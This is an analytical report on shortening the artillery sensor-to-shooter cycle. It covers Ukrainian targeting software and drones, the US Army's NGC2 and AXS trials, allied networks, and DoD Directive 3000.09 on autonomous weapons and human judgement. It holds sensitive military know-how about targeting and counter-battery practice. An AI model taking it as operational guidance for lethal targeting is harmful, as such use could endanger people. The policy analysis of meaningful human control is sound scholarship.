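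Individual settings for each gun make it easier to spread the guns out. In 2014, Ukrainian batteries still lined up with 30 to 50 metres between guns, according to Lisiecki and colleagues. The spacing later grew to several hundred metres for towed guns and up to 1.5 kilometres for self-propelled ones. Some batteries of one brigade changed position 12 to 20 times a day and fired only two to four shells per gun at each stop. This protected the guns but exhausted the crews and left gaps in support for the infantry.

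### Allocation without a chain of command

In a US division, a target passes from one team to the next and can be delayed at each step. A shared map lets all the teams see the target at the same time and work in parallel.

James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the American command that assists Ukraine, stresses in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that Ukrainian commanders delegate the authority to fire to the lowest level able to act. Higher headquarters can watch and redirect effort, but they do not have to relay every request. The Russian officer who called the batteries directly had made the same change. Much of the gain therefore comes from an order that a commander could give without any software.

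Decentralised allocation may match guns to targets as badly as the simple rule in the two-battery example if the first free gun takes each target. Two crews may choose the same target, or all the crews may prefer an easy one. A gun crew also has little reason to save shells for a neighbouring sector. These inefficiencies are usually small when targets appear one at a time and vanish within minutes, but they grow when many targets appear at once and ammunition is short.

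The best evidence of the time saved comes from *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a New York Times report from command posts on the eastern front. A battalion chief of staff told the reporters that the time from a unit's report of an enemy position to the first artillery rounds used to be at least 20 minutes and is now three to five. This is one officer's experience, but he uses the software and does not sell it, and his figure covers a clearly defined interval. Three to five minutes is several times longer than the 30 to 45 seconds claimed for GIS Arta. The newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports a similar reduction for Armor, from about 30 minutes to between five and seven.

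The widely repeated figures for Kropyva are harder to accept. Fontanellaz writes, without naming a source, that it cut the time to engage an unplanned target by two-thirds, to one minute, and the time to open counterfire by 90%, to 30 seconds. That implies earlier times of three and five minutes, both well short of the 20 minutes that the battalion officer remembers.

### Delta and the "software zoo"

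Kropyva and GIS Arta send targets to guns, while Delta gives everyone a common map of the battlefield. The volunteer group Aerorosvidka started Delta after 2014. Its co-founder, Yaroslav Honchar, told the New York Times that they did so because drone reports reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often gone by then. NATO helped pay for Delta. The army largely preferred paper maps until 2022, when Honchar used Delta to track the Russian columns approaching Kyiv, partly from civilians' tips.

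Delta now combines drone video, radio intercepts, satellite images and reports from the ground. Each symbol on its map has a record with a picture, a time and the name of the person who reported it. One officer clicked on a Russian howitzer and showed Méheut and Konovalova when it was first seen, which Ukrainian units had attacked it and how often. This history can keep the next crew from shelling a target that has already been destroyed. In another case, Delta combined scattered sightings that meant little on their own and revealed a hidden Russian gun crew.

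The tools are less well connected than the comparison with Uber suggests. Ukraine's Arms Monitor summarises a 2025 study by the Ukrainian security expert Kateryna Aniskina, who found a "software zoo" of separate systems with no common standard. Soldiers often need several programs on different devices. Users can load data from Delta into Kropyva. Kropyva exchanges data quickly within a unit, but not with neighbouring battalions. If the best-placed gun belongs to a neighbouring battalion, its crew may never receive the fire request unless someone passes it on through Delta or by radio.

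In August 2025 the defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, announced a decree that would make Delta "the only source for all data exchange" in the armed forces. He also said that troops used it to destroy more than 2,000 targets a day, but he did not break down the figure. Janes noted at the time that it was unclear when the change would be complete or whether Delta would become the main command system, since Kropyva remained popular. By 2026 the New York Times was describing Delta as Ukraine's unified system, but a decree alone is not enough to replace Kropyva, which gunners have on their own tablets.

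Delta can also feed fire control software directly. At a NATO exercise in 2024, it sent the positions of friendly forces to TOPAZ, the Polish system on the Krab howitzers that Ukraine uses, as Militarnyi reports in *Ukrainian DELTA System Successfully integrated with the Polish TOPAZ*. For clearance, a gun crew most needs to know these positions. The exercise showed that the connection works, but not that crews at the front rely on it. A user told CEPA, an American think tank, that Delta and Kropyva can both work offline. However, a disconnected tablet shows only what it last received.

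### New sensors and automated recognition

Ukraine has revived sound ranging to find guns that drones miss. Vidar Systems, a Ukrainian company, places five or ten microphones along the front. Each one measures the direction of a shot, and a computer marks the gun's position where three or more directions cross. The company told Ukrainska Pravda that five sensors cover 10 kilometres of front and locate artillery up to 25 kilometres away (*Ukraine launches production of acoustic sensors for artillery detection*, 2025). The set weighs about 25 kilograms, and early batches were already in use at the front.

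The system is less useful at that range because sound takes about 74 seconds to travel 25 kilometres, which is much of the two to three minutes a crew stays in position. A one-degree error in direction also shifts the bearing line by more than 430 metres at that distance. A mortar five kilometres away is a much better target because the sound arrives in 15 seconds and the same error shifts the line by less than 90 metres. This may be why soldiers use the system mainly against mortars.

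Unlike radar, microphones transmit nothing for the enemy to detect. NSATU's *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), a NATO lessons paper drawn mostly from press reports, warns that decoys and cyberattacks can still mislead acoustic sensors. Russian troops have also used acoustic sensing, with several smartphones linked to a tablet.

Ukraine has also automated part of the search through drone video. A program called Avengers scans the feeds in Delta and marks probable vehicles. A person checks the image, labels the object only as precisely as the evidence allows (such as "car" or "howitzer") and publishes it on the map. The defence ministry says that Avengers finds 70 per cent of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes and takes about 2.2 seconds to detect each one. Without a false alarm rate, these figures do not show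 how much work is left for the reviewer. The program is still useful because people cannot watch every feed for hours.

### Drones as rivals to the gun

Targets on Delta's map increasingly go to drone crews instead of artillery batteries. The New York Times reporters watched a duty officer log a running Russian soldier, and three attack drones were in the air within minutes. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and the video to crews from two other units. A strike drone needs no barrel elevation or weather report, and its crew can use the camera to correct the aim all the way to the target.

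Russia turned to loitering munitions (drones that search for a target and crash into it) partly because Ukraine's Western guns often outranged the howitzers that fired Russia's laser-guided shell, the Krasnopol. The Krasnopol reaches 25 kilometres and works badly under low cloud. Early versions of the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, could reach 40 kilometres. A reconnaissance drone usually finds the Ukrainian gun, relays the Lancet's signal and keeps watching until it strikes. If the Lancet misses, the reconnaissance drone's operator calls for another.

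The Lancet flies slowly. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs 15 minutes to cover 25 kilometres, while a shell needs 75 seconds. But the Lancet saves time elsewhere in the targeting loop, because the crew that sees the target also directs the weapon, and the target cannot escape simply by moving. Following a gun to its hiding place seems to matter more than hitting it on the road. Using Russian defence ministry reports, Korowaj counted 1,510 attacks between July 2022 and April 2024, which destroyed 450 targets, only 76 of which were moving.

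Other Russian data suggest that Lancets also did better than guns at counterfire. Over 60 days around the village of Krynky in late 2023 and early 2024, Lancets reportedly scored 20 hits from 37 launches, and artillery eight from 32 missions. Lisiecki and colleagues reproduce these unconfirmed claims but would divide the Ukrainian losses by three or four to allow for decoys and for damaged guns counted as destroyed. One Ukrainian officer told RUSI that his gun still worked after he had seen it "destroyed" online several times.

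Kaushal and Cranny-Evans tested whether Lancets reduced Russia's need for shells. In three sectors, weeks with more recorded Lancet strikes tended to have less Russian shelling, with correlations of around −0.3, which would account for roughly a tenth of the variation. Russia might equally have used Lancets because shells were scarce. The results leaned towards Lancet strikes increasing before shelling fell, but were not statistically significant. The strike counts come from a pro-Russian website, and US European Command funded the study, though it cautiously concludes that the Lancet solved only part of Russia's problem.

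First-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft that a pilot steers through a video headset, have taken over more of the artillery's work against unarmoured targets. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite a pro-Ukrainian source according to which 43 per cent of FPV missions ended in a hit, while jamming stopped about 31 per cent. They contrast this with the 99 per cent reliability expected of an American 155 mm shell. The comparison favours the shell, because a shell can work as designed and still miss its target. Some drones can hold a target automatically in the last seconds if the radio link fades, but Andreasen reports that experienced pilots often prefer to steer by hand because they hit more often that way.

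Russian crews still use guns and drones together. In 2024 their typical attack on a Ukrainian battery began with ordinary shelling to pin it down, continued with one Lancet after another, and ended with a Krasnopol if those failed. Guns can also fire when fog or strong wind grounds drones. Ukrainian gunners responded by hiding each howitzer under layers of netting between missions and preparing several firing positions.

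Both kinds of weapon depend on crews to find targets, and Russia deliberately attacks those crews. Its Rubicon Centre, an elite drone unit, uses electronic reconnaissance to locate the antennas of Ukrainian drone teams, and also attacks the radars and jammers that protect them. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty reported in 2025 that Rubicon had destroyed 70 per cent of the drone units in one Ukrainian brigade. However good its software is, a brigade that loses its drone crews has to find targets with radar, sound and observers on the ground.

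## Shared data networks in the US Army and allied armies

Ukrainian gunners use several programs that do not always exchange data, and American staffs have had much the same trouble with heavier equipment. Intelligence, supply and artillery staffs each had their own systems, and soldiers often had to read a target off one screen and type it into another. Estrada, an Army captain in the 25th Infantry Division, calls this time-consuming and prone to error. The US Army wants NGC2 to end the retyping by giving a whole formation one set of data.

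### A chain or a common store

In a shared data layer, sensors, planners and guns read and write the same data. When an observer reports a howitzer, the report creates one record. The airspace staff can start checking the shell's path while an analyst is still studying the image, and if the analyst corrects the coordinates, the fire direction centre receives the correction too. When systems are linked in a chain, each sends a message to the next, and a staff section learns of a target only when the message arrives.

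If, for example, a soldier needs 20 seconds to retype a target's location and description from one system into another, doing so three times takes a minute, a third of the 180 seconds that the enemy howitzer stayed in place in the earlier example. Any time the message waits unread adds to the delay, and each retyping is another chance to swap two digits.

Engineers can also automate the links between pairs of systems, but the number of links grows quickly. Eight systems that all exchange data directly need 28 links (8 × 7 ÷ 2), and a ninth system adds eight more. With a common data store, eight systems need eight connections and a ninth adds one. The common store mostly saves engineering work. Data for a single mission that crosses two well-linked systems may travel just as fast over direct links.

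Even with a common data store, someone still has to validate the target and clear the airspace. A wrong entry also reaches at once everyone who uses the store.

Walker's *Army leaders discuss operationalizing NGC2* (2026) explains that the Army replaces some older systems and connects others to the new data layer. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit for Congress, divides NGC2 into four layers and adds up what the Army requested for each.

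| Layer | What it provides | Request for fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The programs that soldiers use | $215 million |
| Data | A common source of data for those programs | $140 million |
| Infrastructure | Servers, storage and cloud computing | $1,211 million |
| Transport | Radios, satellite links and other means of moving data | $1,742 million |

The main purpose of the design is to share data, but the data layer accounts for only about 4 per cent of the $3.3 billion. Almost 90 per cent goes to the transport and infrastructure layers, which are heavy on hardware. A gun crew can use a shared record only if its radio can reach it.

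### Taking AFATDS apart

AXS, the replacement for AFATDS, is one of the programs in the application layer. DefenseScoop's *Army taking modular, microservice approach to next-generation fires system* reports that the Army chose to replace the old software rather than update it again because thirty years of additions had left the code so tangled that adding one new munition could take a year, according to Colonel Matt Paul, the project manager.

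The Army therefore planned to split the new software into three programs: one for fire support, meaning the coordination of artillery with the infantry and tanks it supports, one for tactical fire direction, and one for technical fire direction. A soldier at the gun line could run the technical program without the other two, and engineers could change one program without changing the others. The split should also help testing. A wrong barrel elevation can kill friendly troops, so the software that calculates it needs stricter testing than a map screen, where a clumsy design only annoys users.

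The Army first planned to start with fire support at division headquarters, but senior leaders later redirected the developers to tactical and technical fire direction, the functions that send an order to a weapon. As late as April 2024, the military news release *Artillery Execution Suite streamlines flow of data for the modern battlefield* (DVIDS, 2024) reported that AXS would essentially replace AFATDS by 2030.

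In the May 2025 dry run at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, AXS sent a mission to a real rocket launcher for the first time. According to the U.S. Army, the mission started in a joint targeting program and passed through the older software, AFATDS, before reaching AXS. The test showed that AXS could deliver an order to a launcher, which until then only AFATDS could do, but the Army did not publish how long the mission took.

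### Ivy Sting 1 and its successors

The 4th Infantry Division fired the first live cannon shot with AXS on 15 September 2025, earlier than the Army's expected date of early 2026. The shot took place at Fort Carson, Colorado, during Ivy Sting 1, the first of a series of roughly monthly NGC2 exercises. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril and U.S. Army showcase next-gen command and control with NGC2* reports that the crew fired 12 hours after installing a beta version. The article seems to give the account of Anduril, the US defence technology company that leads the division's NGC2 team.

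It also states that crews using AXS are "digitally ready" in under 30 seconds. That interval ends when a gun is connected and can receive a mission, so it is not a sensor-to-shooter or detection-to-fire time. It still matters to a crew that moves after every few rounds and has to reconnect each time.

The number of missions is unclear. Defence Industry Europe counts 26 live missions, while Breaking Defense reports that the division attacked one target with each system. Both may be right if crews fired further missions outside the comparison. Officials told Breaking Defense that they were validating the system, not stressing it. The staff also did not have to choose among several weapons, which is much of the work in a real division.

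In Army Times' *Early drops of new Army command software delight artillerists in drill* (2025), Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, said that AXS can drastically shorten the process from target to shot. Joe Welch, then a senior official at Army Futures Command, called the difference from the old software "just night and day", but neither man gave a specific time.

Army Times also describes a better comparison, from a Project Convergence trial earlier in 2025. An armoured battalion fought an opposing force that used traditional communications. Brigadier General Michael Kaloostian, who led the Army's NGC2 team, said the battalion had a decisive advantage with the new tools and was roughly level with its opponents after the Army took the tools away. Using the same battalion twice removes many differences between units, but the opponents may have learned from the earlier fighting,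 and soldiers who had just trained on the new tools may have been rusty on the old ones. Kaloostian gave no figures for losses or times.

By Ivy Sting 4, in early February 2026, the focus had moved from whether AXS could fire a gun to how much data the network could take in. Breaking Defense's *Army and Marine Corps successfully shared fire mission data at recent exercise* (2026) reports that an Army howitzer fired at a target using Marine Corps data and the Army sent its own firing data back. British and Australian forces connected to the network for the first time. Anduril counted 48 connected points from other services, mostly the Marines. It also said that sensor types had increased from 12 to 20 since the network's earlier version, and data feeds from 14 to more than 70.

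These are real achievements for services whose computers were not built to exchange data. They show how much the network could connect, but not how quickly anyone fired. More data feeds can slow a staff down if nobody filters them.

The division also built a tool that shows the flight paths of all its aircraft on one screen, so staff can plan fire around them. The change from "minutes to seconds" that Major Ange reported for clearance in December came from the same division. Ellis said staff could now recommend with high confidence when and where to shoot, but he did not report how long those recommendations took.

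In a report cited by GAO on the exercises of January and February 2026, the Army Test and Evaluation Command judged the radios and other data transport equipment resilient and effective, although "not stressed to the fullest capacity". The tests therefore did not show how much traffic the network can carry before fire missions start to queue.

### The 5G link in Hawaii

The 25th Infantry Division tried a different version of NGC2, led by Lockheed Martin, which added new data software and applications to the division's existing radios and servers. In February 2026, during the Lightning Surge 2 exercise, the division ran a digital fire mission from observer to howitzer, which leaders at the command post approved with a few clicks.

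Soldier Systems' *Accelerating Transformative Technologies Aids Commanders’ Readiness Across the Pacific* (2026), a reprint of an Army article, reports that the last stretch of that route, from the fire direction officer to the guns, ran mainly over private 5G, a first for the Army, with satellite radios as the second path. Private 5G is a mobile-phone network that an organisation runs for itself. It carries far more data than a traditional field radio, but fire orders are so short that a lack of capacity rarely delays them, so the second path may matter more to artillery than the extra capacity.

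The article also describes how the shared network gives artillery staff data on enemy jamming that used to stay with a few specialists. The staff can now see where satellite-guided shells are likely to meet interference and choose another shell or another position.

Lockheed Martin (2026) adds that soldiers used voice commands to automate tasks and combined drone video, electronic warfare data and damage reports in the digital fires systems. The company says the exercise connected sensors and weapons "in real time", which could mean anything from one second to several minutes. In May the division took the system to the Philippines. According to DVIDS's *Army and industry align common data baseline*, the system simultaneously linked sensors, fires systems and airspace management from the Philippines, Hawaii and the US mainland.

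In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the common data layer for both divisions. Lockheed Martin kept its role with the 25th Infantry Division but now has to help install its competitor's software, as DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* explains. The choice makes sense because two incompatible data layers would have recreated the problem NGC2 was supposed to solve. The decision also makes the Army more dependent on one supplier.

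### Project Convergence-Capstone 6

The hardest test took place at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert from 20 to 29 July 2026. Nearly 10,000 troops, including British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand contingents, tried out more than 90 technologies. Their opponent was the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, whose job is to play the enemy in exercises there. In Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*, a British brigadier said that an opponent free to act made the exercise more demanding than a scripted simulation.

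Ellis thought the common picture of the battlefield was what worked. He told Axios that seeing his own soldiers and the suspected enemy positions let the division bring fire to bear faster (*Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert*, 2026). The U.S. Army also says that NGC2 shortens the digital kill chain and lets soldiers attack more targets in less time. Neither account includes the number of targets or the time per mission, though a ten-day battle between two large forces could have supplied hundreds of measurements.

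The best independent account is DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), by a reporter who spent four days at the exercise and spoke to dozens of soldiers. They liked the live tracking of friendly positions and some of the AI applications, but said that equipment overheated and lost its connection fairly often and that some applications did not show all the data they needed. Temperatures reached about 50 degrees Celsius, and soldiers kept some antennas working by draping them with T-shirts soaked in iced water.

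A missing data field can matter more to artillery than a hot antenna. If the shared map leaves out a platoon, it will still look complete, and the staff may clear a fire mission that endangers that platoon. DefenseScoop does not identify the applications or the missing data, so it is unclear whether fire missions were affected.

### From two divisions to an army

On the day the exercise ended, the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to scale, but it has since delivered only part of the system. In September 2026 III Armored Corps in Texas became the first unit to replace its 2004 network with the new baseline. Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, quotes an Army official as saying that the corps is getting only the transport and infrastructure layers. It will add the data layer and applications later. The new equipment therefore gives the corps satellite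 terminals and servers, but not yet a shared way to run fire missions.

I Corps, based in Washington state and oriented towards the Pacific, is to receive all four layers next, starting with software in October. Its commander, Lieutenant General Matt McFarlane, said that month that the pace depended on resources outside his control. *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026) reports a further Anduril contract worth up to $1.8 billion for the data layer. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) reports that nine other companies share $93.6 million for a year's work on applications.

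Ceder puts the fiscal 2027 budget request at $904 million for research, development and scaling, while Axios and DefenseScoop put it at nearly $4 billion. The larger figure probably includes buying radios and servers.

The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps with the network by the end of fiscal 2032, but GAO found no schedule showing which units would get it in which year and no estimate of its lifetime cost. A rough count suggests that the goal is tight. The 4th Infantry Division has its equipment, and the Army plans to supply I Corps and two more divisions in fiscal 2027. That would leave 11 formations for the next five years, but the Army's yearly cost projection covers two formations, or ten over five years. Officials put the cost of the 4th Infantry Division's equipment at over $1 billion.

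### Allied networks

NATO armies had incompatible artillery computers long before anyone discussed data layers. To link the computers, they set up Artillery Systems Cooperation Activities (ASCA), an arrangement for exchanging standard digital messages between national fire control systems. An American crew using AFATDS can send a mission to a German unit using ADLER, the German artillery's command system, without anyone retyping it. Each country keeps its own software and decides what to send, which is politically easier than sharing a common data store, but the allies can exchange only the kinds of message they have agreed on.

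In 2022, despite the agreed language, American officers were still urging European allies to connect their guns, as Sprenger (2022) reports in *US artillery officials nudging European armies to link their big guns*. That July, at an exercise in Germany, a US artillery brigade worked alongside a multinational brigade from 11 countries. Major General Stephen Maranian, who commanded US artillery in Europe, concluded that countries with only a few guns to spare could combine them into useful formations. He hoped neighbours would form regional clusters, for example in Scandinavia and the Baltics. The exercise tested how the forces were organised, and he gave no figures for speed.

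In June 2026, General Olivier Coquet, head of the French Army's technical section, announced a "kill web" to link sensors and weapons (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France prepares Ukraine-inspired ‘kill web’ for battlefield awareness*). A kill web offers several routes from a sensor to a weapon, whereas a kill chain has only one. The French Army will first build its web around Atlas, the artillery command system made by Thales, and then extend it to other weapons for dynamic targeting. The project is part of Arcadia, a larger effort to make allied command systems work together. Starting with Atlas is sensible because it already connects to guns, but Coquet described a plan in progress and gave no test results.

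Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, which similarly aims to pass a target from any sensor to whichever weapon suits it. British troops have also connected to NGC2 in the American exercises. Germany is fitting army vehicles with digital radios to carry data, under a programme called D-LBO, which has been delayed. Its gunners can't make much use of faster software without those radios.

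Public information on Israeli and Chinese systems is harder to assess. The Israeli manufacturer Rafael markets Fire Weaver as a network that passes a target from a sensor to a suitable weapon and gives both the same view of it. The Pentagon's annual reports on China describe a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, which uses networks and AI to find weak points in an opponent's forces and direct strikes at them. These are a seller's description and a rival's interpretation of Chinese doctrine, and neither includes how long an Israeli or Chinese battery takes to answer a call for fire.

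### Racing against other armies' claims

The people buying these networks mostly justify them by citing Ukraine. Coquet wants a kill web "just like the Ukrainians". Major General James Bartholomees, who commands the 25th Infantry Division, cites Ukraine as the reason to shorten the firing cycle, and I Corps studies the war through the American headquarters that assists Kyiv. Dan Driscoll, the US Army secretary, says the side that senses, processes and strikes fastest wins, and he considers moving too slowly more dangerous than moving too fast.

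Speed relative to a rival does matter when two batteries are targeting each other, because the faster one may destroy the slower. But a rival's best time is the wrong standard for how fast American gunners need to be. If a Russian crew leaves its position after two minutes, American gunners have two minutes to hit it, whether China needs ten seconds or ten minutes for the same task.

The best-known figures, such as Russia's "literally 10 seconds", are too unreliable to serve as goals. A general who tries to match them may spend heavily on faster messaging when the delay actually comes from clearance or a shortage of drones. France and the United States could copy Ukraine's practice of letting junior commanders approve fire, although they may have good reasons not to, such as busier airspace.

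### Fielding before the tests are finished

Critics of NGC2 say the Army is fielding the network faster than it is testing it. In late 2025 the final version of the annual defence bill included a clause that would withhold half the programme's money until the Army explained its plans for buying, testing, integrating and fielding the system, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*. Security concerns, including those in an internal Army memo of 2025, added to the doubts. The Army had not had time to analyse the data from Capstone 6 when it announced that it would scale NGC2, and General LaNeve, the vice chief of staff, said the same week that it still had to go through the lessons.

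The trouble comes partly from using the same events to develop a system and to evaluate it. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, saw "inherent tensions between testing and experimentation" in the Army's network exercises of the mid-2010s, because the two need different scenarios and different data. Developers want to change the software as soon as something breaks, but testers need it to stay the same long enough to measure how often it fails.

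The Army's case for developing software quickly is stronger than its slogans. Ellis told Army Times that his division "didn't want the perfect product" but a working one it could help improve. Soldiers describe a fault at an open meeting, and developers send back a fix within days or weeks. Slow development doesn't guarantee quality either, as TACFIRE showed. GAO criticized the missing schedule and costs, but found that the Army's way of collecting feedback and adjusting the product matches what leading companies do.

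LaNeve has also promised to drop anything that does not perform as advertised. But the first deliveries, to III Armored Corps, include hardware, and it was hardware that overheated and lost connections in Capstone 6. Welch said that data and applications for higher headquarters would be easier to provide than radios and small computers for front-line units. The corps may be getting sturdier models than the ones that overheated, since its set includes larger satellite terminals and servers.

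Fast iteration is good at finding faults that users notice, such as a dead antenna or an empty field, but less good at finding rare errors in fire missions. Even if all 26 live missions at Ivy Sting 1 went perfectly, that would not confidently rule out a failure rate as high as one in nine, because AXS would still have about a 5 per cent chance of 26 straight successes at that rate. To rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the Army would need about 3,000 successes in a row, all with essentially the same software.

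The Army can test each update by running thousands of simulated missions through both AXS and AFATDS and investigating every case in which their gun settings differ. No army will fire 3,000 live missions for each update, but simulation takes some computing time and would catch many errors in the ballistic software. The Army could keep changing the maps and menus every week.

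## Human judgement in a fast targeting cycle

Testing can show whether AXS calculates the right barrel elevation, but not whether a gun should fire at a particular target. In the US systems described so far, a person still makes or approves that decision. As computers shorten the other steps, approval takes up a larger share of the total time, which gives commanders more reason to shorten it too. How much the person contributes depends on what the software and earlier orders have already settled.

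### Automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous

A fire-direction computer is automated: once a person has given it a target, it works out the gun settings by fixed calculation. The word does not tell anyone who chose the target. For that question the US military relies on Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sorts weapon systems by how they get their targets:

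- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find, track, identify and rank possible targets, choose the moment to fire and steer a munition, as long as the operator controls the selection.
- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it.

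A system that waits for an officer's approval before each shot can be semi-autonomous, but one that fires unless the officer objects within ten seconds is autonomous. The officer's screen may look much the same in both.

Under the directive, a specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. An operator therefore cannot select all enemy howitzers in the morning and classify everything the system does that day as semi-autonomous.

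The directive does not fit artillery well. It does not apply to unguided munitions, which include most shells, or to systems that are not weapon systems. It covers weapon systems that point out possible targets to an operator, so it may well cover targeting software built into a launcher, but it may not cover a separate intelligence program that sends targets to the same launcher. The glossary has no entry for decision-support systems, although most new artillery software is of this kind.

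The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls the term flexible because no single level suits every case. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had kept the phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it. Some flexibility is sensible, since stopping an incoming rocket leaves far less time to think than planning the next day's bombardment. But without a minimum level of judgment, it is hard to show that anyone has broken the rule.

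Other parts of the directive are more concrete. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request new instructions. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this approval, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attack, provided they engage only equipment and not people. The directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense reported when it was released.

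The directive was still in force in September 2026, when Oliverio cited it as the Pentagon's current requirement. Eight months earlier, a new Pentagon strategy had called for an "AI-first" force. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions should be updated because nobody agrees what "autonomous weapons" means.

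Congress may write the central phrase into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a draft of the annual defence bill, finished in June 2026, would require the department to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment". A law would stop a future Pentagon from dropping the requirement by reissuing the directive, but "appropriate" would remain just as vague. The clause will take effect only if it is in the negotiated text that the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December and the bill becomes law.

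### Three hard cases

Suppose a radar locates an enemy gun. Software checks the map, picks a battery, calculates the settings and shows an officer a finished fire order that needs one click. This is nominally semi-autonomous, because the directive lets a system point out targets if the operator keeps control over selecting them. But the directive defines selection as identifying a target for engagement, and here the radar and the software identified the target. The officer may know nothing about it except its coordinates.

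Without the operator's click, the system would be autonomous. The directive does not accept a standing order to fire at every radar fix in a zone as an operator's selection, because the order covers a general class of targets. The exemption for defending bases probably would not apply, because it covers systems that intercept attacks, and shelling a gun 20 kilometres away is hard to describe as interception.

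A shell that searches for a vehicle after firing is harder to classify. Germany's SMArt 155, for example, releases two small munitions that scan the ground as they descend. The directive treats a munition that finds its target after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only what the operator selected. The shell is therefore semi-autonomous if the crew fires it at a tank column that a drone is watching, but it works as an autonomous weapon if the crew fires it at a road where tanks might pass, because nobody has selected the target it picks.

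Movement makes the distinction even less clear. A vehicle travelling at 36 kilometres an hour covers 750 metres during a 75-second flight. If the shell searches a circle 200 metres across, the chosen vehicle will have left the circle before the search begins, and another may have driven in. The directive sets no minimum probability of hitting the right target. Using such a shell is much easier to justify against parked vehicles, or where a drone has checked the surroundings just before firing.

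A driverless launcher raises the fewest questions under the directive, although it looks the most like a robot. It drives to a firing position, aims its rockets and waits. It is semi-autonomous, even though it drives itself, because a distant operator chooses every target. It would no longer be semi-autonomous if engineers added a mode that let it fire by itself at positions located by radar whenever the radio link failed. A weapon with such a mode needs the senior review even if the army expects to use the mode rarely.

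Soldiers standing beside a gun may notice that it is pointing at the wrong hillside or that someone has walked in front of it. The launcher lacks this safeguard, which is separate from target selection.

The directive's categories show who formally selects a target, but not reliably how much thought went into the choice. The officer with the radar fix may exercise less judgement than the crew that watches a tank column for ten minutes before firing a searching shell.

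### Where people decide

People make many of the decisions in a fire mission hours or days before it starts. Software stores these decisions as settings and applies them when a target appears.

| Question | Decided beforehand and stored | Decided during the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Which targets matter most? | Priorities and weights for each type of target | Whether an unexpected target should jump the queue |
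| Is this a real and lawful target? | Lists of protected sites; the score an object needs before software flags it | Whether the evidence supports this identification |
| Does the mission endanger friendly troops or aircraft? | Boundaries, no-fire areas and safety buffers | Clearance, when a mission touches one of these or crosses busy airspace |
| How much force? | Shell, fuze and number of volleys for each type of target | Changes for this location, such as fewer shells near houses |
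| Who approves? | Delegated authority and rules on which missions stop for review | Approval, refusal or referral to a higher commander |
| When should firing stop? | Limits on the number of volleys | Correcting, repeating or ending the mission |

A decision that a commander stores in the system in advance is still a human decision, and often a better one than an officer could make in 30 seconds, because the commander may have had a day to think and a lawyer to consult. But the commander made it without seeing the particular target. For example, guidance written on Monday might prescribe 24 shells for any rocket launcher. If a launcher is parked beside an occupied farmhouse on Wednesday, someone still has to notice the farmhouse and change the order.

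Splitting the decision also creates a risk that each person relies on the other. The officer at the screen may assume that the commander's guidance has settled how much force is acceptable, while the commander assumes that the officer will catch the exceptions. Both can then make their decisions without weighing the use of force against the harm to the people in the farmhouse.

### Approval without control

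On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Oliverio reports. She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge the recommendation, and she doubted that someone supervising several systems could spot an error and step in before it did harm.

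More time or staff helps only if officers have the information they need and are free to refuse. An officer could study a radar fix for an hour without learning whether the gun is beside a school, because that takes a drone or an up-to-date map. Another officer may have a clear picture but no authority to refuse, or may have to explain every refusal to a superior but never an approval.

Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the commission that compressing the steps before a strike makes it difficult to determine whether meaningful human discernment took place. A log may record that an officer approved a mission at 14:03:20, but not what the officer was thinking. Armies could also record how long the order was open, which images the officer looked at and how often the officer refuses missions. This evidence would be indirect, but an officer who approves 200 missions in a row after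 two seconds each is probably not checking them.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, thought policymakers debating how autonomous a system is should also ask whether it relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. He said statistical systems can give substantially different outputs after fairly small changes in the input.

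Chapa's questions are useful for artillery because they separate two kinds of software that both give an officer a result to approve. A ballistic program is highly automated, but it gives the same settings for the same inputs, and engineers can test it against known answers. An image-recognition program, however, may label the same object differently because a shadow has moved. An officer with 30 seconds should use them to review the label and leave the barrel elevation to automatic checks.

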